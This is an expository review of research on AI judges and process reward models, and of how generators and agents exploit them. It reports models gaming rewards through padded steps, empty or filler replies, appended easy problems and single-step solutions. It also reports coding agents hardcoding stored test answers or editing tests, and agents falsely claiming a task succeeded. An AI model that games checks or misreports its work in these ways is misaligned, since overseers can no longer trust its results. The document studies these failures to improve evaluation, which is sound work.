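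The other failure started with the generator. If the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs, the generator can begin producing empty or obviously wrong ones. The judge earns almost the full reward by correctly scoring these near 0. Since one model does both jobs, that reward also reinforces writing bad programs, and the generator loses nothing by submitting an empty program for a problem it would have failed anyway. The judge is accurate only because these programs are trivial to judge. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues trained the judge only on pairs that contained at least one correct program.

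That rule brings back the problem with accuracy, because at least half of the programs the judge sees are now correct. A judge that always gave a score of 1 would earn 0.5 on a mixed pair and 1 on a pair of correct programs. One that always gave 0 would earn 0.5 and 0, so approval is now the better default. The trained model did not come to approve everything in these experiments, since it became better at choosing among its own solutions. On one programming benchmark it solved 53.9 percent of the problems this way, compared with 47.4 percent for a model trained to score solutions one at a time. Still, anyone who filters a judge's training data should check what an approve-all judge would earn on it.

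Training a judge to give reasons for its verdicts can also fail. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that criticize two responses and then choose the better one. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its criticism was flawed 26 percent of the time, and for one 7-billion-parameter judge the figure was 44 percent. Training on verdicts alone also seemed to encourage bland praise. A judge trained this way used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often than one that had also learned from human criticism, which favored words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated".

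To improve the criticism, Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge for making the same points as a human critic. At first they counted only how many of the human's points it covered, and it learned to write far too many criticisms because extra ones did not lower its reward. They then used a measure that also penalized points the human had not made. Late in a long training run, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became very long and its reward for criticism rose, while its reward for correct verdicts fell. This is the same padding as in the ten-step example, except that here the judge restated a true point for credit. To address this, the researchers had the model that compared the criticisms check for repeated arguments first.

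### One model as generator and judge

A model that judges its own work may also approve wrong solutions because it repeats the mistakes that produced them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each model judged its own solutions, those of related models from the same developer, and those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. Judges also accepted more of another model's wrong solutions when that model's solutions were more similar to their own. In two families of Qwen models, reasoning training made models reject fewer of their own correct solutions but accept more of their own wrong ones.

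Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its gain, which is the share of approved solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. With g for the latter and A for the share of solutions that the judge approves, this works out as

gain = g(1 − g)J/A

An approve-all judge has a gain of zero, because the solutions it approves are no better on average than the full set. If half the solutions are correct, the careful judge from the table has a gain of about 0.32. In the experiments, gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from unrelated models.

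Judges may approve nearly everything partly because strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model is unlikely to find errors that the first one missed. The kind of task matters too. Judges helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions of fact, where the judge needs the same knowledge as the generator. In mathematics and logic, checking a solution can be easier than finding it.

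Questions about medical images are a hard case of this kind. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models that read both images and text. The models answered such questions and then judged the answers, accepting 71 percent of the wrong ones on average. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that each judge's odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

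A judge that solved the question afresh, without seeing the proposed answer, still made the same or a compatible error in 79 percent of cases. *S²R* (2025), which trained models to check and correct their own work, also found that checking by solving again was biased towards calling answers correct, while checking from a different angle gave more balanced verdicts. Jin and colleagues took a similar approach. They asked what visible detail would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then had the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged independently of the proposed answer.

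Repeated judging and revision can make these errors permanent. When Jin and colleagues had a model judge and revise its own answers over five turns, between 67 and 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent ended up correct. Wu and Raghunathan saw a related pattern on hard mathematics problems, where an untrained judge's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. Repetition alone can cause some of this. If a judge accepts 20 percent of bad work and its errors are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of accepting at least one of ten bad attempts.

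Researchers often describe a model's leniency towards its own work as self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of open-ended tasks, defines this as a model's tendency to favor its own responses when it acts as a judge. But a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, favoritism cannot be the reason.

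Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama-3.1-8B had seemed to favor its own wrong answers 33.5 percent of the time, but it favored other models' wrong answers even more often. Some self-preference remained. On one set of open-ended tasks, it grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from nothing measurable at 3 billion parameters to about 12 percentage points at 32 billion.

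The same doubt applies to the odds that Jin and colleagues report. A model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. Their finding that models repeat the same error even when they cannot see the first answer also suggests a shared blind spot more than favoritism. Concealing who wrote an answer might fix favoritism, but it does not help a judge that would have made the same mistake. A judge from another model family is more likely to help, as long as its solutions are not too similar to the generator's.

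## What happens when models are trained or searched with step scores?

Step scores can cause failures even when the judge is not especially lenient. In most of the main experiments, the judge was a process reward model (PRM) that did well on error-detection tests. Training or searching with its scores still produced long, empty or unfinished work instead of answers.

### Single words and emoji

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The model received a reward for a correct final answer, plus a score for each step from a PRM of the same size. Its solutions grew much longer, and it ended up less accurate than a model trained on the outcome reward alone.

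One of its solutions begins with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98, although they contain no mathematics. Later steps are single words, such as "ready" and "nothing", or an emoji. The solution's total score was 146.42.

The PRM rated the emoji and the two words as poor, giving them 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. But when step scores are summed, any step with a positive score raises the total, so 100 steps at 0.15 add 15 points. The stalling inequality therefore applies even to judges much stricter than one that approves everything. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by editing correct solutions. Adding nonsense to the end or repeating a step from the middle greatly raised the total.

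One of their fixes, called clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and discards whatever is left above zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

With clipping, most steps receive zero reward and bad steps receive a negative one, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its total reward. The outcome reward must then provide all the incentive to solve the problem. Clipping stabilized training for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

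Another patch is to penalize repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instructs the judge to flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 points for it if the model has not reached the exact answer. This works only if the judge notices the repetition, which the PRMs in the table from PRMBench seldom did.

### Why summing taught a model to plan without solving

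Cheng and colleagues studied the problem most fully, in the paper that introduces the PURE training method. For their judge, they trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, one point above the previous best PRM. On PRMBench, its weakest category was simplicity, which covers redundant and circular steps.

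In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards. The table shows this credit for a wrong solution from one of Cheng and colleagues' training runs, and its last column shows the alternative they propose. The first three steps of the solution set out an approach, and the other six carry it out. Negative scores mark steps that the PRM rated as wrong.

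| Step | Score | Credit, summed | Credit, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With summing, training makes the three planning steps more likely even though they led to a wrong answer. It makes all six solution steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM rated as correct. Planning is easy to get right and the errors occur in calculation, so over many problems the model learns to plan and then stop. In one example, given a trigonometric expression, the model writes seven steps with headings about which identities to use. The last step is to add up the results to get the final value, but the response never gives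 a number.

### Valuing a response by its worst step

The alternative in PURE is to judge a response by its lowest step score. If the scores are r₁ to rₙ and the worst step is number w, the credit for step t is

G(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they didn't affect the minimum. In the table, the worst step is number 7, so the first seven steps all get −0.70 and the planning steps lose their advantage. Padding also stops helping, because a hundred restatements scored 0.9 each would add 90 to a sum but cannot raise a minimum.

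In practice, Cheng and colleagues keep the usual summing code and change the scores that go into it:

new score = r × exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all the steps)

This gives low scores more weight. As the constant T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum equals the minimum. They used T = 0.1, which would make the credits in the example about −0.66 for the first five steps, −0.58 for the next two and −0.01 for the last two.

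They tested both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on five sets of competition problems.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 |
| Outcome reward only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, worst step | 49.3 |
| Worst step, plus outcome reward on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

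When the model was trained on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at round 25, and by round 80 the model was well below where it had started. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. When the reward was based on the worst step's score instead, the model reached a given accuracy in about 30 percent of the rounds it needed with the outcome reward.

The difference between summing the step scores and using the worst step's score is large, but the differences among the last three rows are less certain. The five scores reported as averaging 49.3 actually average 48.3, the same as for the outcome reward alone. The rise to 53.3 comes almost entirely from one contest set, AMC23, where the score went from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four sets rose by 0.6 points. These figures are for the best version of the model saved during training, and the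 version trained on step scores alone later got worse.

### "Happy Birthday." and other ways to say nothing wrong

The worst-step rule removes the reward for extra steps, but it doesn't require progress. In the ten-step example from the first section, the full solution and the stalled one both have a lowest step score of 1, and so does the first line on its own. A short response also has fewer chances to contain a mistake.

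Cheng and colleagues found that in every run with step scores alone, the model eventually stopped solving the problems and replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this began at round 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so a harmless remark gets a high score even if it is the whole response. An empty response cannot receive an outcome reward, and adding that reward on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The evidence for this stability is stronger than the evidence for the gain in average score.

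In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with a different judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepted nearly all redundant steps on PRMBench. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from AIME, a hard high-school math contest, and scored each response by its worst step. Within 100 rounds, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The generator answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the judge to mark down.

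AIME is far too hard for a model the size of their generator, so its accuracy could not fall much. In a second run, which used a different PRM with 1.5 billion parameters and took the score of the last step as the reward, accuracy never rose above 3 to 4 percent. This time the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. On new problems its responses earned an average reward of 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. When Tiwari and colleagues had the responses reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so wording accounted for about 43 percent of the gain.

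### The one-step response and the five-update collapse

Cheng and colleagues also saw a model put its whole solution into a single step. The cause was the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. In one version, they subtracted the average score per step once for every step in the response. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses both have a worst-step value of 0.9. A response with ten steps gets 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, while one with a single step gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

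The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. One of its solutions works through a triangle problem in a long unbroken block and reaches a wrong answer. The PRM could no longer score each step separately, as it was meant to. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by using a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

Another collapse came from the outcome reward. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B with doubled step scores and applied the outcome reward to a tenth of the problems. For hundreds of rounds, some wrong responses were long and repetitive without doing any harm. At round 361, responses with correct answers began to repeat in the same way. The answer checker scored only the final result, so it gave these responses full reward. By round 365, accuracy and reward had dropped sharply.

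The researchers then tried giving no reward to responses in which a program found repeated text. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words. The PRM could in principle have caught the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it. So an outcome reward prevents empty answers, but it can still reinforce padding around a correct one.

### Three ways to exploit ScalePRM

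The PRMs described so far output only a number for each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They trained the generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO, comparing sixteen solutions to each problem.

The simplest reward was the final verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. It worked well as long as the solution also had to follow strict format rules. The generator's average score on six sets of math problems rose from 34.5 percent before training to 47.4 percent with this reward, compared with 43.9 percent when the reward came from checking against known answers. A reward decided by coin flip did not change accuracy, as the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts for a judge with a J of zero.

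Without the format rules, the generator learned to exploit the same verdict. It attempted the problem, gave an answer and then appended a different problem that it could solve. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes. The correct answer is 204, but the generator answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and did so again. The judge gave the response full marks. The generator's reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds, while its accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

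The second failure, step inflation, appeared when they added step scores to the verdict. If the judge marks k of n steps as correct and its verdict is y, the reward is

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Padding can raise a solution's average step score when the solution contains mistakes, because extra correct steps dilute them. It has no effect when every step gets the same score, as in the approve-all example of the second section. A solution with 3 wrong steps out of 19 averages 0.84, and adding 20 easy, correct steps raises the average to 0.92. That adds only 0.03 to the reward, but when all sixteen solutions get the same verdict, such small differences decide which ones GRPO reinforces.

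Rahman and colleagues show the generator solving the same problem in 19 steps at round 80 of training and in 39 steps at round 270. The later solution uses separate steps to note that one expression is a number in base b, that another is too, and that both need converting. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, so inflation does not necessarily make a given solution wrong. But this reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four designs they compared.

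Solutions also grew longer under a design called selective advantage, which cancels the penalty for steps judged correct in a failed solution and the reward for steps judged incorrect in a successful one. The judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so selective advantage could cancel most of the penalty for a long failed solution.

In the third failure, the generator learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of step markers. Each correct step earned 1/K in a solution with K steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each and a single correct step earned 1. Both totals are 1, but this design, like the faulty baseline in PURE, subtracts an average once per step, which favors the single step. With an average of 0.1, ten correct steps total zero and one correct step totals 0.9 (before scaling). The judge still tried to divide the text into parts,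 but it usually marked the first part correct, and that was enough to earn the reward.

### A search that kept choosing correct steps

Step scores can also guide a model that is not being trained. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a beam search, which develops several partial solutions side by side. The search kept five of these, sampled five possible next steps for each, and continued with the candidates whose step scores had the highest product. The judge was again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the main generator had 1.5 billion parameters.

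One olympiad problem defines a sequence that starts with a positive integer a and continues with xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + 1. The task is to find the largest k such that y₁ to yₖ can all be prime, where yₙ = 2^(xₙ) − 1. The answer is 2, and the proof depends on showing that y₃ cannot be prime if y₁ and y₂ are. The search first computed x₂ = 2a + 1 and x₃ = 4a + 3, then x₄ and x₅, then x₆ and x₇. By its eleventh step it had reached x₂₁ = 1,048,576a + 1,048,575, and it never addressed which yₙ could be prime.

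These formulas are all correct, and the PRM gave nearly all the steps 1.000. The steps of a solution that reached the right answer scored 0.903, 0.944, 0.939 and 0.989, which multiply to 0.79. The lower scores were reasonable, because a step in a proof is less certain than a routine calculation. But a search that picks the highest product will choose the routine calculation whenever the generator offers one.

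Fadeeva and colleagues do not count how often this happens, and the overall results have more than one cause. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in mathematics (MATH and OlympiadBench), science, common sense and logic.

| Method | MATH | Olympiad | Science | Common sense | Logic | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 587 |
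| Search by step scores | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Same search, majority vote at the end | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 19,911 |
| 25 solutions, majority vote, no judge | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 14,778 |

On average, the search did slightly worse than a single solution while producing about 34 times as much text. It helped in mathematics, the PRM's own subject, and all the losses were in other subjects. Much of the loss came from choosing the finished solution with the best step scores. Taking a majority vote among the finished solutions instead raised the average by 11 points. Even then, the search barely beat a vote among 25 ordinary solutions, which required less text and no judge.

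Ranking partial solutions by a separate estimate of their chance of success worked better, solving 58.7 percent of the problems with 12,337 tokens. Replacing the product of the step scores with the worst or the average score made almost no difference, solving 45.8 and 46.7 percent. The search mostly compares partial solutions with the same number of steps, so the length effects that caused problems in training largely cancel out.

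### What depends on how the scores are combined

Across these experiments, the step scores reflected validity more than usefulness. Steps that advance a solution are more likely to contain a mistake than steps that only restate or announce something, so a careful judge will often score them lower. How the model responds to those lower scores depends on how the system combines them.

Here are three hypothetical responses to the same problem. The first is a complete solution, with nine steps that score 0.95 each and one difficult step that scores 0.80. The second is the same solution with ten added restatements that score 0.97 each. The third is a single opening sentence that scores 0.99.

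| Combined by | Complete solution | Padded solution | Opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.35 | 19.05 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.935 | 0.953 | 0.99 |
| Worst step | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

None of the four rules ranks the complete solution first. The sum favors the padded solution, and the other three favor the opening sentence. These results match the failures in training, where summing produced long runs of steps and the worst-step rule produced empty responses. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also lists both patterns, responses with many unnecessary steps and responses with extremely few steps. An outcome reward would rank the opening sentence last but would give the complete and padded solutions the same score.

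The rule for combining step scores matters less when the judge only chooses among existing solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product of the scores with their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), which corrects for length. The test replaced one of 32 solutions to a problem with a copy of another with one step removed, and recorded whether the chosen solution changed. Averaged over seven judges and two sets of problems, the choice changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product, which tends to rise when a solution has fewer steps.

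Yet on unedited solutions scored by a Qwen PRM, both rules chose correct answers to 447 of 500 easier problems, and to 372 and 369 of 500 harder ones, even though they chose different solutions for 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones. The generator had not been trained on the PRM's scores, so it had no chance to learn what the PRM overlooks. That may be why a PRM can do well at choosing solutions and still fail as a training reward.

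All the generators in these training and search experiments were open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the judges had at most 14 billion. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reward tied to the final answer, also reports that ordinary step rewards rose while accuracy fell, again with small models. The one public sign from a much larger system comes from DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025. Cheng and colleagues note that its developers listed PRMs among the approaches that had not worked for them.

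This evidence doesn't show how often current frontier models are trained on step scores, or how they would respond to that training. A more capable generator may find ways to exploit the reward sooner. It also solves more problems legitimately, so an outcome reward has more correct solutions to reinforce. A more capable judge may recognize padding that these PRMs missed, but only if it checks for progress as well as mistakes.

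## Does a stronger judge notice that an agent has stalled?

A judge may approve work that leads nowhere because it has the facts it needs but is too weak to read them correctly. A more capable or more critical model should then do better. But a better model won't help if the facts that matter never reach the judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that can use tools, gives typical examples of such facts: files, database records, the state of a screen and the results of running a program. A judge that reads only the agent's account may see none of them.

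The two reasons interact, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 agent runs succeed and 100 fail. All the successful runs end with the message "refund issued", and so do 70 of the failed ones. The other 30 end by reporting failure. Even the strongest judge, if given only the final message, can do no better than accept every "refund issued" and reject the rest, because those 70 failures end with the same message as the successes. It accepts 70 percent of the failures and rejects none of the successes, so J = 1 − 0.70 − 0 = 0.30. The information a judge is given limits how high J can be, and the judge's ability, including its prior knowledge, determines how close it gets to that limit.

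### A sign-up page with a hidden count

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested the two explanations against each other. Their agent edits the sign-up pages of a web app to get more visitors to sign up. After each edit, a simulator calculates how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. The number depends on whether the pages contain a clear call to action, how large the landing page is, how many steps the sign-up takes and how long the text is. The simulator runs on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before every run that the agent could not reach it.

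A run has six cycles. In each one, the agent proposes a change and a judge decides whether to publish it. If the judge rejects the change, the pages return to the last accepted version. Only the judge and its feedback vary; the agent, its tools and its task stay the same.

In the first arrangement, the agent judges itself. A change passes if the agent has edited the files and explained why the edit is an improvement. In the second, the judge is a stronger model than the agent. It reads the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions are to require evidence and reject changes by default, and they include a warning that decorative additions can bloat a page and drive visitors away. In the third, the judge accepts a change only if the simulator's count has gone up.

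The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles (three arrangements, three runs of each, six cycles per run), but the number of sign-ups did not rise in 56 percent of them. The table gives averages over each arrangement's three runs, all of which began at about 33 sign-ups.

| Judge | Accepted when the count did not rise | Accepted when it rose | J | Highest count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
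| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger, critical model | 40% | 62.5% | 0.23 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Reads the real count | 0% | 100% | 1 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Self-judgment approved every change. The stronger model rejected half of all the changes, so it was not especially lenient, but it often rejected ones it should have approved and also approved some it should have rejected. Its J is 1 − 0.40 − 0.375, or about 0.23.

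Even 0.23 may overstate the judge's ability, because the percentages come from only 18 changes. The judge accepted five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that didn't. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 at random would do at least this well about a third of the time.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a restyled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would reduce friction, and sign-ups fell by 23. It accepted a short line of social proof (text about other satisfied users) above the call to action, and sign-ups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites because of suspected broken links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

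In one run under self-judgment, the agent began with 33 sign-ups and raised the count to 47 by removing two unnecessary steps. A new headline and a clear call to action took it to 95, and removing a verification step took it to 104. The agent then added social proof (down 6), an email field on the landing page (down 1) and a customer's testimonial (down 6), and finished at 91. The agent logged all six changes as improvements. The early edits fixed obvious faults, so changes that seemed plausible were also effective. Once those faults were gone, the plausibility of a change was a poor guide to whether it would raise sign-ups.

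The third judge also reported the new count to the agent after each change, which might have helped the agent choose better changes. To check this, Park and Choi repeated the test with only "accepted" or "rejected" as feedback. The final count averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, so most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes.

### A task with visible criteria, and a real deployment

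To test whether the strong judge had failed because it couldn't see the outcome, Park and Choi ran a control task with five requirements that anyone can check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors, accepting every change that met more of the requirements and rejecting the rest. Self-judgment still accepted every change, although half of those changes achieved nothing.

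This is good evidence that the model could judge carefully when given the criteria. However, the control task is also easier, because counting words and form fields takes much less skill than predicting how visitors respond to a page. A cleaner test would have kept the original task and shown the judge the simulator's formula.

A real case prompted the experiment. A consumer web service ran an autonomous loop for 61 cycles over six weeks, and the loop judged each cycle from its own transcript. A cycle passed if it produced a new way of analyzing the situation. All 57 cycles that the loop evaluated passed, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The loop detected the stagnation, but analyzing it counted as new analysis, so that passed too.

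The operators then added a separate process that read the outside measures and rejected cycles without results. Afterward, the agents switched from analyzing to releasing things. The new process changed both what the judge could see and what it rewarded, so the case can't show which change mattered. Park and Choi use the case only as motivation and don't name the service.

The controlled experiment is also limited because it had only three runs per arrangement, one agent model and one strong judge, and its visitors were simulated. How often a plausible edit does harm depends on simulator weights that the researchers chose. They defend the choice by citing experiments on real websites, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas experts expected to work had no effect or made things worse.

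Park and Choi also widened their definition of a false approval. Their registered plan covered only approved changes that left the count unchanged, and they added changes that lowered it. Under the original definition the error rate is zero for all three judges, because every useless change that the first two accepted lowered the count. The wider definition makes more sense, and Park and Choi report the results both ways, but the main hypothesis passed only after this amendment.

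The third judge's record is perfect by construction, because the same count decides its verdicts and grades them. It is also perfect only by that measure. The strong judge once refused to let the agent drop a verification step because that would only inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. Many companies would agree, but the simulator counted seven more sign-ups, so the refusal was scored as an error. A judge that requires a higher count every time would also block preparatory work whose benefits come later.

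### The same model with more to read

Other experiments use many more cases, keeping the judge fixed and changing only what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk, wrote a script that handles every request correctly, and inserted one fault at a time. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. Every faulty run has a correct version, so J is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of correct versions that it flags.

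Four of the six types of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters, given only the request and the reply, flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged exactly as many of the correct twins, so J was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

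The instructions account for part of the improvement. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, its J on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1. Ability also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family, given the same full record and instructions, flagged all 100 correct runs, for a J of about zero. The larger model also missed visible faults. One type of fault adds an invented promise to the reply, and of four such promises, the model flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases.

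Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, made a similar comparison with text that models had written from source documents. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replies that its sources don't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it flagged the answer because one source gave a price per square foot.

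Three judges whose prices differed more than tenfold assessed a large set of labelled claims. Their reported balanced accuracies correspond to a J of 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

When a system revises its answers in response to a judge's criticism, a judge without the relevant facts can be worse than no judge. On a test of following instructions, criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84 to 70 percent. Telling the system to revise without any criticism raised it from 84 to 87 percent. Few real judges have so little information, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements did almost as much damage.

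### Cheating that is visible in the code

If missing evidence is the main obstacle, a judge that only reads should do well when everything it needs is in the text. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that such judges did do well. They gave coding agents hard programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the tests, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by altering the tests. Language models then read each problem and the finished program and decided whether the program was an honest attempt.

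On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed four cases. A stronger judge clearly helped here. Hidden tests added little, and a few programs that relied on shortcuts passed all of them.

Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose tests contained a wrong answer. The judge never saw the tests, so a program written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. The researchers confirmed only 12 cases in 308 submissions, and they reviewed few submissions that no check had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also expect cheating to be easier to spot in short contest programs than in large projects.

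*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies large projects, using a set of tests as the judge instead of a model. The agents had to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel, and could run tests that each check one feature. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, combines the features in ways that the written specification requires. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for more capable agents but did not disappear. Among the worst runs (at the 90th percentile), it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

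The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. At one stage, an agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line version that recognized each test program and returned a stored answer. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

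The visible tests could not have exposed the stored answers, because they checked only the output. A judge that read the code, like those in EvilGenie, would have had a good chance of finding them. The evidence a judge needs therefore depends on the failure, and running a program is not always more revealing than reading it.

Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often the features worked separately but not together, which is closer to unfinished work than to cheating. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

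### Evidence that judges fail to use

The results in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) are the hardest to explain by missing evidence. Advani studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when the records show otherwise. The main data are runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the correct one. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended in a false claim of success. By model, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

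Five models then judged a sample of runs under five prompts. One prompt had them go through the conversation turn by turn, and another removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tool output. Advani measured how often a judge rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64. Three of the models also received the full task specification, which contained more than the agent had known, and the best of them scored 0.63.

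Yet the conversations contained useful information. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on runs with known outcomes, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, and nearly as well without the agent's closing message. The judges seem to have relied on tone. They rated runs with confident words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

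Two details limit this result. Advani picked out false successes by their confident wording, so these are the failures that sound most like successes. Unlike the judges, the classifier had learned from labelled outcomes which phrases tend to go with failure. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67.

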